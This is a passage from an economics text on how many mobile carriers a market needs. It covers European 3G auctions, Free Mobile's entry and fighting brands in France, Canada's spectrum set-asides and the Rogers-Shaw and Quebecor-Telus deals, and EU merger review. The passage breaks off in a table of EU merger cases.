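Klemperer calls the Dutch auction a blunder, and it was one for the treasury. He helped design the British auction, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he had predicted the Dutch result. The Netherlands still ended up with five 3G carriers, as many as Britain. But it lost revenue and a new entrant, which might have competed harder than firms with existing customers to protect.

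Denmark had the same problem, with four licences and four incumbents, and chose sealed bids. A newcomer won a licence, leaving one incumbent without one. There were still four 3G carriers, but Klemperer expected more competition because the losing incumbent could continue as an MVNO.

Italy's auction rules allowed the government to withdraw a licence if serious bidders did not outnumber licences. Withdrawing one would have made the auction look competitive but left the market more concentrated for the life of the licences. In Belgium and Greece nobody bought the fourth licence, so the number offered was only an upper limit on the number of carriers.

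### Germany leaves the number to the bidders

Germany offered twelve blocks of spectrum and let each bidder take two or three, so there could be anywhere from four carriers, if every winner took three blocks, to six, if every winner took two. The rule was in effect a spectrum cap of three blocks, with a minimum of two for a workable network.

The case for this design is that carriers know better than the government how much a third block would improve a network with two. But a carrier's bid for a third block may also reflect the value of keeping a rival out. Klemperer would have fixed the number of licences beforehand. There was already some evidence from the British auction, where newcomers, and probably the smaller incumbents, valued a small licence almost as much as a large one. This led him to think that five or six carriers had been about right for Britain.

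Seven firms took part. Early on, one of them, MobilCom, told a newspaper that if its rival Debitel failed to win a licence, Debitel could become a virtual operator on MobilCom's network. That looked a lot like an offer to reward Debitel for quitting. Debitel dropped out when the price had reached 55 per cent of the British level per person. That left six firms, with enough blocks for each to have two.

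The auction could have ended there if the two largest carriers, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone-Mannesmann, had settled for two blocks each. But both stood to gain if another firm left. In the simple Cournot model, having five carriers instead of six would raise each one's profit before fixed costs by 44 per cent if total revenue stayed the same. The departing firm's two blocks would also let each of the big carriers have a third block. However, they could only drive out another firm by raising the price of the blocks they would be buying anyway. Each extra €100 million per block would cost a carrier that ended up with two blocks €200 million, and the weaker firm might still refuse to leave.

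A large carrier should therefore either settle at once or keep bidding until someone quits. Vodafone-Mannesmann seemed ready to settle, and ended several of its bids with the digit 6, apparently to signal that it would accept six carriers. Deutsche Telekom kept pushing the price up, then gave in just as the price neared the level at which the weakest bidders had dropped out in Britain. All six carriers won two blocks each, the same division they could have had when Debitel left. Between Debitel's exit and the end of the auction, revenue rose from about €360 to €615 per person, an additional cost to the carriers of roughly €21 billion in a country of 82 million people.

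Austria used the same rules three months later, and only six firms entered. Telekom Austria had said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others were too. The auction ended almost immediately, at about a sixth of the German price. In both countries the bidding produced the largest number of carriers the rules allowed, but it's hard to treat this as evidence of the right number, because Deutsche Telekom had given up too early in Germany and the Austrian firms did not want to compete.

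Two of the six German winners were newcomers: MobilCom, which had France Télécom's backing, and Quam, a joint venture between Telefónica of Spain and Sonera of Finland. Neither built a lasting network. European telecoms shares fell by more than a third in the months after the British auction. In August 2001 Sonera returned a Norwegian 3G licence to the government without compensation, and by September the shares had lost over two-thirds of their value. Quam began selling service over a rented network in late 2001 and stopped in 2002. France Télécom cut off MobilCom's funding that year, and MobilCom sold its network equipment to a rival, E-Plus, and returned its licence in 2003. The regulator later revoked Quam's licence for failing to build the required coverage. The two companies' four blocks, a third of what Germany had auctioned, went unused until the government sold them again in 2010.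 A merger in 2014 reduced the other four carriers to three.

The high licence fees only partly explain these failures. Telefónica's group had paid more than $7 billion, which it couldn't recover by leaving. If it had expected revenue from customers to cover even the remaining cost of building and running a network, it would have done better to carry on. Its exit therefore suggests that by 2002 there was no room for a sixth carrier, though the fees may have made it harder for MobilCom to survive on borrowed money. The collapse in expectations for 3G makes it difficult to say how many carriers Germany could have supported in calmer conditions.

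### France fills its fourth place

France chose its carriers by comparing applications and set the same fee for each licence. In January 2001 only two firms accepted the fee, which would have raised €330 per person if all four licences had sold. Klemperer thinks other firms may have valued a licence that highly but held out for a discount. The government later cut the fee, and Bouygues Telecom took the third licence in 2002, but nobody took the fourth.

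That left Orange, SFR and Bouygues, and they weren't competing very hard. In 2005 the French competition authority fined them €534 million for sharing confidential data on new and departing customers, and for agreeing from 2000 to 2002 to keep their market shares stable.

The government invited applications for a smaller fourth licence in 2009 and awarded it to Free Mobile, part of the internet provider Iliad. Free paid €240 million for a single paired block, slightly more per block than the incumbents, which had each paid €619 million for about three. The incumbents complained that Free's price was too low. They had a better argument against the other help Free received. The licensing rules gave it access to their older 2G networks and regulated what they could charge for connecting its calls.

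Free also needed coverage while it built its network, so it signed a roaming agreement with Orange. It could begin roaming once its own network reached 27 per cent of the population. Roaming mattered at the start because Free had, on average, fewer than a third as many 3G antennas as Orange between 2012 and 2014. The regulator later insisted that Free phase the agreement out, because a carrier that can roam indefinitely has much less reason to build.

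Free launched in January 2012 without fixed contracts, subsidised handsets or high-street shops. Its average price through 2014 was about €11.50 a month, compared with about €32 for Orange's main brand. By the end of 2014, Free had about 20 per cent of subscribers. All three incumbents had launched cheap online brands (Sosh from Orange, Red from SFR and B&You from Bouygues) on a small scale in the second half of 2011, a few months before Free arrived. They revised their prices immediately after its launch.

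### Why the cheap brands appeared when they did

A fighting brand is a product that an established firm introduces to compete with a low-cost newcomer. It also takes customers from the firm's own expensive plans, so it may be worth launching only once a newcomer is taking those customers anyway. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2018), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, tested whether this explains when established firms launched fighting brands in France.

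They used survey data on the plans of about 6,000 people from late 2011 to the end of 2014, and official records of every carrier's antennas. They then estimated how people choose between plans. In their model, the value of a plan to a customer is

*α* × log(income − price) + value of the plan's other features + personal taste

where *α* measures how much money matters. The other features include network quality and the data allowance. Because income enters through a logarithm, a given price rise puts off poorer customers more than richer ones.

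On average, a plan lost about 3 per cent of its customers when its price rose by 1 per cent. Most went to another plan, since a 1 per cent rise in all prices reduced the total number of subscribers by only about 0.1 per cent. The model estimates that when Sosh raised its price, 19 per cent of the customers who left went to Free. When Orange raised the price of its main contracts, only 11 per cent of those who left went to Free, while 28 per cent went to SFR's equivalent contracts.

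Bourreau and colleagues couldn't observe the carriers' marginal costs, so they worked them out from prices. For a firm that sells one product and maximises its profit, a demand elasticity of 3 implies a margin of a third of the price, so marginal cost is the other two thirds. They extended this method to firms with several products and to the wholesale prices that MVNOs pay. The average margins they estimated were 33 to 40 per cent, somewhat above the 22 to 34 per cent in the companies' accounts.

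Once they had costs and demand, they could remove Free, or any of the cheap brands, and recalculate every carrier's prices and profits. The table shows what each incumbent's brand was worth over three years, before subtracting the fixed cost of running it.

| Incumbent | Gain from launching alone if Free never entered | Loss from not launching once Free and the other brands were there |
|---|---|---|
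| Orange | €429 million | €354 million |
| SFR | €289 million | €230 million |
| Bouygues | €402 million | €311 million |

These figures are hard to reconcile with each firm acting on its own. Orange's decision not to launch Sosh before Free entered makes sense only if the brand cost at least €429 million to run, and its decision to launch afterwards only if it cost at most €354 million. No single figure explains both decisions, and the same is true of SFR and Bouygues. In the usual theory of fighting brands, a single incumbent that launches a cheap brand before a rival enters takes customers only from itself. With three incumbents, each could have taken customers from the other two even before Free entered.

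Bourreau and colleagues suggest that the three were tacitly colluding, with each holding back a cheap brand as long as the others did too. They assume that if one carrier broke ranks, the others would launch cheap brands as well and never withdraw them. Holding back is then worthwhile if

Π(C) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ Π(D) − *f* + *δ* × [Π(N) − *f*] / (1 − *δ*)

Π(C) is a carrier's profit per period while all three hold back, Π(D) is its profit in the period when it launches alone, and Π(N) is its profit per period once all three have launched. The fixed cost of running the brand is *f*, and *δ* is the weight the carrier gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. Each carrier weighs a steady profit from holding back against one period of higher profit, after which the restraint ends permanently.

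Free's arrival lowers all three profits, so in principle it could make collusion easier or harder. Entry reduces the reward for restraint, because Free takes customers who would otherwise have stayed on the incumbents' expensive plans. But it also makes a cheap brand less profitable. By the study's estimates, restraint was possible before Free entered and harder to sustain afterwards if the brand's fixed cost was below €285 million for Orange, below €175 million for SFR, and between €145 million and €194 million for Bouygues.

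Nobody outside the companies knows whether their costs fell in those ranges, and the range for Bouygues is narrow. The calculation shows that collusion could explain the timing, but doesn't show that it happened. The earlier draft had ruled out the alternative that the companies decided independently, while the journal version, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021), *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, calls it "difficult to rationalize". *Fighting brands, competition, and consumers*, a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, adds that the evidence concerns incentives and needn't imply anything illegal.

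Coincidence is less plausible, because French carriers had plenty of examples to copy and all waited until Free was about to enter. Incumbents in 23 other OECD countries have launched cheap brands, in 20 of those countries before 2011 and on average in 2006. Complacency might also explain the delay, since firms with comfortable profits may not look hard for new products until something threatens them. Under either explanation, the fourth carrier changed how the other three behaved. The cartel model that the FCC cited in 1999, in which four firms collude as reliably as three, leaves out the difference between an established carrier and a newcomer with no expensive plans to protect.

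### Who gained from Free's entry

Bourreau and colleagues then estimated how much customers and firms gained or lost between 2012 and 2014, in millions of euros. The estimates exclude fixed costs.

| Source of the change | Customers | Firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free's new plans | +2,270 | −1,204 | +1,066 |
| Price changes on existing plans | +854 | −698 | +156 |
| The incumbents' cheap brands | +1,439 | −340 | +1,099 |
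| All together | +4,562 | −2,241 | +2,321 |

Customers gained about €4.6 billion, or 7.7 per cent of the industry's revenue. Half of this came from the addition of Free's plans, nearly a third from the incumbents' cheap brands, and less than a fifth from price changes on existing plans. Orange's prices on existing plans fell by 1.3 per cent and SFR's by 2.4 per cent, while Bouygues's rose by 0.7 per cent. In the basic Cournot model, a fourth equal carrier cuts the price by nearly 7 per cent at an elasticity of 1.5, but that model has only one product and one price. In France many people paid less because they moved to a cheaper plan, and a comparison of prices on old plans would largely miss that saving.

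It is less certain that France as a whole came out ahead. The total gain of €2.3 billion leaves out the cost of Free's network and of running the cheap brands. If the collusion explanation is right, the three brands cost between €145 million and €654 million, which leaves roughly €1.7–2.2 billion to set against Free's fixed costs over those three years. Those three years of benefits shouldn't have to cover the whole cost of the network, which lasts much longer. But much of Free's income came from customers who already had a carrier, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing.

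The €4.6 billion estimate for customers is uncertain too, with a standard error of about €0.9 billion. It takes the carriers' antennas as given, so it excludes any change in service from incumbents building faster or slower in response to competition from Free.

There is little direct evidence on that point. The incumbents reportedly lost about 30 per cent of their revenue per subscriber in the two years after Free's launch, so they had less money to invest. Yet between early 2012 and mid-2014 they increased their 3G sites by 18 per cent and their 2G sites by 6 per cent. Data use was growing quickly, however, and they might have built more or fewer sites with three carriers. The number of sites also doesn't show how much they spent on each one.

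### The plan to divide SFR

In June 2026, Iliad joined Orange and Bouygues in an agreement that would take France back to three carriers. The companies plan to buy SFR for €20.35 billion and divide it among themselves, according to TelecomTV's *French telcos agree trailblazing €20.35bn M&A deal*. SFR's owner, Altice France, had rejected an earlier offer in 2025. It ended that year with €15.6 billion of net debt, and the wider Altice group owed about €52 billion.

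| Buyer | Price | Main assets |
|---|---|---|
| Bouygues | €8.55 billion | SFR's business division, 3.3 million mobile and 2.6 million fixed-line consumer customers, and the mobile network in less populated areas |
| Iliad | €6.2 billion | The Red brand with 6 million customers, another 2 million customers, and 50 MHz of spectrum |
| Orange | €5.6 billion | About 4 million mobile and 1 million fixed-line customers, and 47 MHz of spectrum |

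Red, which SFR created to compete with Free, would therefore belong to Free's owner. The buyers would jointly own most of the remaining network, the shops and the computer systems, and SFR would continue to manage them for at least 30 months after the sale.

Splitting one of four similar-sized carriers among its three rivals leaves a more even market, and so a lower HHI, than merging it with one of them. But under the French plan, unlike in an ordinary merger, every surviving carrier is a buyer, so no independent carrier would remain to win over dissatisfied customers or take spectrum that the authorities ordered the buyers to sell. To replace SFR, the authorities would have to find a new entrant, as they did in 2009, or strengthen an MVNO.

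The companies' main argument, as Bouygues puts it, is that the deal will increase the capacity to invest in French networks over the long term and make them more resilient. Kester Mann of CCS Insight, a research firm, told TelecomTV that removing a major rival would reduce competition, but he thought approval "odds-on" after regulators in Britain and Spain had allowed similar deals.

French officials will now make that decision. The deal is legally three linked mergers, one for each buyer. Iliad earns much of its revenue elsewhere in Europe, so the European Commission had jurisdiction over its part, while Orange and Bouygues had already begun talks with the French competition authority. On 15 July 2026 the Commission agreed to Iliad's request to transfer its part to France as well. Clubic (2026) explains that EU law allows such a transfer when a merger threatens competition in a market confined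 to one country.

The authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, has said that approval isn't certain in an already very concentrated market. But he said the authority hasn't concluded that going from four carriers to three would necessarily harm competition, according to Journal du Net's *La Commission européenne renvoie l'examen du rachat de SFR*. The authority expects the review to take at least 18 months. Eighteen months from the July referral is January 2028, so the sale is unlikely to close in the second half of 2027, the earliest date Clubic gave.

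## Canada's reserved spectrum for a fourth carrier

Canada first tried to add mobile carriers in 1995, when it licensed two newcomers. Telus bought one in 2000 and Rogers bought the other in 2004. That left three national carriers, Bell, Rogers and Telus, which by 2007 had 94 per cent of the market. The government tried again in 2008, and for the next fifteen years used reserved licences, spectrum caps and merger conditions to get a fourth carrier into every region. The sums below are in Canadian dollars.

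### The 2008 auction

The auction covered 105 MHz, mostly in the advanced wireless services (AWS) band at 1.7 and 2.1 GHz. The government reserved 40 MHz for newcomers, which it defined as firms with less than 10 per cent of national mobile revenue. This definition included large cable companies and two provincial phone companies that already ran mobile networks. The Government of Canada (2007) said the reserved spectrum would be less than 14 per cent of all mobile spectrum in use after the sale. Carriers also had to offer roaming, according to Mondaq's *Canada launches AWS auction*, and newcomers could not sell reserved licences to the three incumbents for five years.

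The bidding raised $4.25 billion, nearly three times the $1.5 billion the press had expected. Rogers spent the most, $999 million for 20 MHz across the country.

| Newcomer | Spent in 2008 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Quebecor (Videotron) | $555 million | Opened a network in Quebec in 2010 |
| Globalive (Wind) | $442 million | Opened in 2009; Shaw bought it in 2016 |
| DAVE (Mobilicity) | $243 million | Opened in 2010; Rogers bought it in 2015 |
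| Shaw | $190 million | Never built a network; sold the licences to Rogers in 2015 |
| Public Mobile | $52 million | Opened in 2010; Telus bought it in 2013 |
| Bragg (Eastlink) | $26 million | Opened in Atlantic Canada in 2013 |

The three incumbents spent about $2.6 billion on roughly half of the spectrum, and the other bidders together spent about $1.6 billion on the rest. The other bidders therefore paid around 40 per cent less per megahertz. Some of the gap arises because 15 MHz outside the AWS band sold cheaply, even though it was open to everyone.

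Canada's ownership rules almost kept Wind from opening. The law required Canadians to own and control telecoms carriers, but Orascom, an Egyptian company, held about 65 per cent of Globalive's equity and had supplied most of its debt. In October 2009 the telecoms regulator, the CRTC, ruled that Globalive didn't qualify. The cabinet overruled the CRTC in December, and Wind opened that month. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011) noted in *Efficiency or Competition?* that both incumbents and newcomers then challenged the cabinet's decision. One court struck it down in February 2011 and another restored it in June. In 2012 Parliament exempted carriers with less than 10 per cent of the market from the ownership limits.

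Wind spent its first eighteen months raising money and signing up customers while it was unclear whether it could legally operate. The ownership rule had also prevented foreign carriers with money and experience from bidding on their own in the 2008 auction.

### Sales to the incumbents

In late 2013, Telus bought Public Mobile, the first of the new carriers to be sold. The government approved the sale because Public Mobile's spectrum came from a block that had been open to all bidders.

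Mobilicity held reserved spectrum. Telus offered $380 million for the company in May 2013, but the government refused to waive the five-year ban on reselling that spectrum. It also announced that even after the ban ended, it would reject transfers that concentrated too much spectrum among a few carriers. Mobilicity sought protection from its creditors that September, and Telus tried again to buy it but failed.

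In 2015 the government let Rogers buy Mobilicity for $465 million, along with Shaw's unused licences. In return, Rogers passed some of the spectrum to Wind. For two years the government had kept incumbents from buying Mobilicity, but this had not made the business profitable. By then the government was trying to save one newcomer in the big English-speaking provinces instead of two.

Wind's foreign owner stopped funding it, and Wind withdrew from the 700 MHz auction shortly before bidding began in January 2014. A group of investors bought the company that year for about $300 million, including debt. Shaw, a cable company in western Canada, paid $1.6 billion for it in 2016 and renamed it Freedom Mobile.

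### Later auctions and the size of the discount

The government favoured smaller carriers in each of its main auctions after 2008, though it alternated between set-asides and caps.

| Auction | Rule | Revenue | Price of reserved spectrum, per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MHz (2014) | Each incumbent limited to one of the four best paired blocks | $5.3 billion | None reserved |
| AWS-3 (2015) | 30 of 50 MHz reserved | $2.1 billion | About 3% of the open price |
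| 600 MHz (2019) | 30 of 70 MHz reserved | $3.5 billion | About 40% of the open price |
| 3500 MHz (2021) | Up to 50 MHz reserved in each area | $8.9 billion | Not comparable |
| 3800 MHz (2023) | 100 MHz cap across the 3500 and 3800 MHz bands | $2.2 billion | None reserved |

In the 700 MHz auction, three incumbents had one block each, which left the fourth block for another bidder. Videotron won seven licences for $233 million, including some in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia, while Rogers spent $3.3 billion. RCR Wireless reported that the auction nevertheless failed to produce a nationwide challenger.

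The government reserved more than half the spectrum in the AWS-3 sale, which Meyer (2014), in *Canada looks to bolster new entrants (again) with AWS-3 auction*, described as another attempt to attract newcomers. Telus and Bell paid about $2 billion for the 20 MHz open to them, or $100 million per megahertz. Smaller carriers paid about $100 million for the other 30 MHz, or a little over $3 million per megahertz. Most regions had only one serious newcomer left, so almost nobody was competing for the reserved blocks.

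At the open price, the 30 MHz of reserved spectrum would have cost $3 billion, which is $2.9 billion more than it sold for. That discount is an upper limit on the subsidy, and the true subsidy was much smaller. Telus and Bell were bidding for only 20 MHz, and the price would have fallen if the government had opened all 50. Their bids may also have included the value of keeping spectrum from competitors.

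Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Technical, Policy and Licensing Framework for Spectrum in the 600 MHz Band* (2018) again restricted the transfer of reserved licences. The discount on these licences was smaller than before because Shaw and Videotron both needed low-band spectrum and spent about $750 million between them. In 2021 Videotron paid $830 million for 3500 MHz licences, many of them for areas outside Quebec where it still had hardly any mobile customers.

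### What the 2008 set-aside cost

Hyndman had also co-written an official report on the 2008 auction. With Parmeter, he tried to work out what the spectrum would have been worth if the incumbents had been free to buy all of it. Nobody can observe what a licence is worth to a bidder, so they inferred it from who won what. Suppose bidder *a* won licence *i* and bidder *b* won licence *j*. If the two could have raised their combined profit by swapping, the auction left an obvious gain unclaimed. They assumed that no such pair existed, so that

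profit of *a* with *i* + profit of *b* with *j* ≥ profit of *a* with *j* + profit of *b* with *i*

with each bidder's other licences unchanged. They compared only swaps that the set-aside rules allowed.

Hyndman and Parmeter then assumed that profit depends on a bidder's financial strength, the population its licences cover and how well those licences fit together geographically. Some versions also included total spectrum and the number of competitors. They used a computer to find the weights on these factors that satisfied as many of the inequalities as possible, and their preferred versions satisfied about 95 per cent. With those weights, they could calculate total profit for any other division of the licences.

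The researchers estimated that total profit would have been 6.7 to 11.1 per cent higher if the three incumbents had shared all the spectrum. They applied these percentages to the auction's revenue and put the cost of reserving spectrum at up to $471 million. If Rogers had won all the spectrum, the gain would have been about 30 per cent, or $1.28 billion, but they thought that outcome very unlikely.

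The $471 million is a weak estimate of lost revenue because a carrier's profit from a licence differs from what it pays for that licence. The published version, *Efficiency or Competition?* (Hyndman and Parmeter, 2015), describes the cost only as a profit loss of about 10 per cent. Some versions also count weaker competition as a gain, since it raises carriers' profits.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers measured the geographic fit between licences. Their preferred measure gives more credit for a region where the bidder won more spectrum. With the simpler measure, which ignores the amount of spectrum, giving everything to the incumbents *lowered* total profit in five of the six versions. Their preference is reasonable, because a carrier with 20 MHz everywhere can offer better service than one with 10 MHz in only some regions. But the study is stronger evidence that the set-aside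 had a moderate cost than that the cost was close to 10 per cent.

They also calculated that customers' savings from a price cut of $1 a month would exceed the $471 million loss in just over two years. Canada had about 18.6 million mobile phones in 2006, so the cut would save users $223 million a year. Most of that saving would be a transfer from the carriers, though.

### The incumbents' complaints

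In *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*, a critique commissioned by Telus, the economist Christian Dippon found that the auction's revenue was 138 per cent above the average prediction, mainly because of arbitrage. A firm could buy a reserved licence without competing against the incumbents, wait five years and sell it to one of them. The reserved 40 MHz was 44 per cent of the AWS spectrum, so the incumbents also had less to bid on.

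The 2008 set-aside may have raised revenue if it pushed up bids for both reserved and unreserved licences. That would weaken the complaint that set-asides cost the treasury money. The complaint was much stronger by 2015, when the reserved blocks sold for almost nothing.

Some firms profited from reselling licences. Rogers paid about $350 million for licences that Shaw had bought for $190 million and left unused for seven years. In 2017 Quebecor sold an unused Toronto licence to Rogers for $184 million, nearly double what it had paid in 2008, and sold other licences outside Quebec to Shaw for $430 million. The sale to Shaw at least moved idle spectrum to another challenger, Freedom. But a longer resale ban, or a deadline for building a network, would have made speculation less attractive.

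Other critics looked at what the incumbents could have done with the spectrum. Jeff Church and Kent Fellows of the University of Calgary concluded in 2023 that the 2008 set-aside had a "substantial opportunity cost", according to the blog post *Spectrum set-asides*. The post also says the policy "failed dismally at inducing new competition". That criticism applies more to Mobilicity and Public Mobile than to Videotron, which used its reserved spectrum to become a lasting competitor in Quebec.

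### Prices where a fourth carrier was strong

The best evidence for the policy comes from comparing prices across regions. In 2019 the Competition Bureau, Canada's antitrust agency, told the CRTC that Bell, Rogers and Telus charged 35 to 40 per cent less in areas where a smaller carrier had more than 5.5 per cent of the market. The Bureau compared the same three companies' prices in different places, so differences in quality between carriers can't explain the gap.

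Regional differences might still explain part of it. Videotron entered Quebec with a cable network, a well-known French-language brand and customers to whom it could sell bundles, so it may have succeeded in a province that was unusually open to a new carrier. But the threshold suggests that a newcomer needed to win customers, as well as hold a licence, to keep prices down.

Later official estimates were more modest. Videotron's prices in Quebec were on average 20 per cent below those in the rest of Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on competitiveness in the telecommunications sector* (2022). François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, soon made that 20 per cent difference a condition for a merger.

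### Rogers and Shaw

In March 2021 Rogers agreed to buy Shaw for about $26 billion including debt. Shaw earned about 83 per cent of its revenue from cable, internet and other fixed-line services, but it also owned Freedom, the fourth carrier in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia. The deal would have given Freedom to one of the three incumbents.

Rogers first proposed selling Freedom to financial investors, and the Competition Bureau objected. In May 2022 the Bureau asked the Competition Tribunal, a specialist court, to block the merger. Rogers and Shaw then agreed to sell Freedom to Videotron for $2.85 billion before Rogers took over the rest of Shaw. The Bureau still objected. It argued that Freedom would compete less effectively without Shaw's cable network, and that Rogers would still gain the customers of Shaw Mobile, Shaw's second mobile brand, which it sold in Alberta and British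 Columbia.

Much of the case depended on whether the Tribunal should judge the original merger or the revised deal, in which Videotron would buy Freedom. The Bureau wanted it to start with the original merger, which would have left the companies to prove that the sale of Freedom cured the harm. The Tribunal refused. Torys' *Competition Tribunal rejects the Bureau's challenge of the Rogers-Shaw merger* (2023) reported that the Tribunal called this approach "divorced from reality" because the original merger was no longer going to happen. The Bureau therefore had to show that competition would suffer even if Videotron bought Freedom.

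The Bureau could not show that the deal would substantially lessen competition. It had conceded that the sale of Freedom would protect competition in Ontario, home to about 72 per cent of Freedom's customers, so only Alberta and British Columbia remained in dispute. Each of those provinces would still have four carriers after the deal. Rogers would have about 26 per cent of the market in Alberta and 40 per cent in British Columbia, compared with a threshold of 35 per cent in the Bureau's guidelines.

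In *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Rogers Communications Inc and Shaw Communications Inc* (2023), the Competition Tribunal also relied on Videotron's record in Quebec and its detailed plans for the West. Videotron had bought VMedia, which sold internet service over other companies' lines, so it could offer bundles. The Tribunal expected three firms to sell bundles in the West, where two had done so before. VMedia's dependence on rented lines made it a weaker base than Shaw's cable network, but Videotron also got favourable access terms as part of the sale. Videotron was an established carrier taking over a working network, unlike Dish, the satellite-television company that US authorities chose for a similar role.

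An appeal court upheld the ruling on 24 January 2023. The minister still had to approve the transfer of Freedom's licences, and he used that power to get commitments the Tribunal hadn't required. He approved the deal on 31 March 2023.

### What Videotron promised

Videotron had to keep Freedom's licences for ten years and freeze existing customers' prices for five. It also had to spend $150 million on Freedom's network and offer new plans at least 20 per cent cheaper than the incumbents' equivalent plans of 10 February 2023. The incumbents' cheapest plan cost $85 a month for 25 gigabytes, so Freedom's equivalent could cost at most $68. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Undertakings of Quebecor Media Inc. and Videotron Ltd*, if Videotron misses the target for 5G plans, it owes $25 million for each year from the third to the tenth, up to $200 million in total. Rogers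 made separate commitments on jobs and rural coverage, with penalties of up to $1 billion, as The Hamilton Spectator's *Ottawa approves $26B Shaw takeover* reported.

The price target was simple to check, but falling prices soon made it easy to meet. Mobile prices in Canada's consumer price index fell 26.6 per cent in the year after the sale. If the incumbents' $85 plan had followed the index, it would have cost about $62, which is below Freedom's $68 ceiling. The advertised price may have fallen less, because the index also counts a larger data allowance as a price cut. Inflation will gradually make the fixed ceiling harder to meet, but for now competition probably constrains Freedom's prices more than the contract does.

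The $25 million penalty is also small. Quebecor's mobile service brought in $492 million in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the penalty is little more than 1 per cent of a year's mobile revenue. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2023), a consumer group, called the promise of a new national carrier and lower prices "smoke and mirrors" and doubted that the conditions could offset the harm from the merger.

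### Freedom under Videotron

Prices have continued to fall. Quebecor (2024) announced that it had met all nine of its commitments, and credited Freedom with much of the 26.6 per cent drop. Its chief executive, Pierre Karl Péladeau, later cited official statistics for a 35 per cent fall over three years, as HeadTopics reported in *Quebecor $31 Billion Telus Bid Tests Canada Telecom Competition*. Quebecor was assessing its own compliance, and prices had been falling before it bought Freedom. The figures are evidence against the prediction that the sale would leave Freedom too weak to compete, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to Freedom rather than to cheaper data and changes in regulation.

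Videotron has also gained customers quickly. It added 311,000 mobile lines in 2025, according to Quebecor (2026), and a record 136,700 in the third quarter of 2026. Its average revenue per user rose 2.9 per cent over the year to that quarter, the fourth gain in a row according to Blake (2026) in *Quebecor Q3 2026*. Revenue per user rose because customers were moving to more expensive plans and Quebecor was offering fewer discounts, according to HeadTopics' *Quebecor reports Q3 profit of $302.6 million*.

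In July 2026 Freedom Mobile (2026) announced a network expansion to reach another 500,000 people in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia. Its customers can now get service across most of the country, but in many places Freedom provides it by renting capacity from the three incumbents under rules the CRTC adopted in 2021 for regional carriers.

### The fourth carrier bids for the third

On 16 November 2026 Quebecor announced a C$31 billion offer for Telus. Quebecor had 4.62 million mobile customers and Telus had 10.4 million, according to TelecomTV's *Telus mocks C$31.3bn takeover offer from Québecor*. The merger would create Canada's largest mobile company and leave three national carriers.

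Péladeau says the merger would save money for investment and help Canadian firms compete with satellite services such as Starlink. AM800 CKLW's *Telus sees 'serious concerns' with Quebecor's $31B takeover bid* reports that Quebecor expects to save $160 million a year in operating costs and $235 million in capital spending. Some of the savings would come from running one network instead of two, but savings in fixed costs don't necessarily lower prices. Telus says the offer is too low and doubts that regulators would approve it.

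Competition law has become stricter since the Rogers case. Under 2024 amendments, the Tribunal presumes that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The companies must then prove otherwise. According to HeadTopics' *Quebecor's Unsolicited $31 Billion Bid for Telus Threatens Canadian Telecom Competition*, Dwayne Winseck, a professor at Carleton University, calculates that a merger of Quebecor and Telus would give the combined firm 38 per cent of subscribers and raise the HHI by nearly 600 points. Legree (2026), in *Quebecor-Telus merger will automatically be considered illegal*, points out that the presumption doesn't rule the deal out.

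The 2023 commitments may not do much to prevent Quebecor's proposed takeover of Telus. They require Videotron to keep Freedom's licences until 2033, which it could do even if Quebecor, its parent company, bought Telus. According to Global News' *Alberta government opposed to Quebecor's proposed takeover of Telus*, Alberta's government opposes the deal because Quebecor would have little reason to use Freedom to win customers from Telus if it owned both. Prime Minister Mark Carney has been more open to consolidation, and said that fewer firms can mean more competition in some circumstances.

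Bell's parent, BCE, is another possible partner for Telus, according to Global News' *Bidding war for Telus expected, analysts say, as Quebecor calls out Bell*. That merger would also leave three national carriers, but Videotron and Freedom would remain independent of the other two.

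## European mergers from four carriers to three, cleared with conditions

When Canada's Competition Tribunal allowed Rogers to buy Shaw, it relied on Videotron to replace Shaw as a competitor. The European Commission, which reviews the EU's largest mergers, has relied on similar replacements since 2006. It has let carriers merge on condition that they help another company compete, either by renting it part of their network or by giving it the means to build its own.

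### The legal test

The Commission has to decide whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition (SIEC). If it would, the companies can offer remedies, and the Commission can prohibit the merger if the remedies are inadequate (European Commission, 2026).

Before 2004 the test was whether a merger created or strengthened a dominant position. That test worked badly for mobile markets. If the third and fourth carriers in a country merge, the new company may still be smaller than the market leader, and so not dominant, yet prices may rise. Under the current test, dominance is only one way a merger can harm competition.

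To see why prices might rise, suppose carriers A and B merge. When A raises its price, 25 of every 100 customers who leave go to B, which makes a profit of €10 a month on each. Before the merger, A lost that profit. Afterwards the merged company keeps it, so each customer who leaves A costs the company €2.50 a month less than before. Economists call the result upward pricing pressure:

pressure on A's price = share of A's departing customers who go to B × B's profit per customer − saving in A's marginal cost

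The merger would have to cut A's monthly cost per customer by at least €2.50 to remove the pressure to raise prices. That pressure depends on how many customers see A and B as close substitutes and how many good alternatives remain, not on the merged company's rank in the market. The other carriers may also raise their prices, because they gain customers when the merged company becomes more expensive.

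The Commission used the new test in this way when T-Mobile bought tele.ring, a small Austrian carrier, in 2006. T-Mobile would not have become the market leader. *3 Legs Good* (2026), a survey of the European cases by the Maltese law firm GVZH Advocates, reports that the Commission was concerned about losing tele.ring as a "maverick", a firm that disrupts the market by competing unusually hard. After the Commission blocked a British merger in 2016, the EU courts had to settle how much proof it needs in such cases.

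### The main cases

Hutchison, the Hong Kong group that won Britain's fifth 3G licence, also owned carriers in Austria, Ireland and Italy and took part in three of these mergers.

| Merger | Decision | Carriers | Remedy | Remedy taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile and tele.ring, Austria | April 2006 | 5 to 4 | 3G spectrum and mast sites | Mainly Hutchison |
| T-Mobile and Orange, Netherlands | 2007 | 4 to 3 | None | None |
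| Hutchison and Orange, Austria | December 2012 | 4 to 3 | Network access for MVNOs; spectrum, sites and roaming for a new carrier | UPC as an MVNO; no new carrier |
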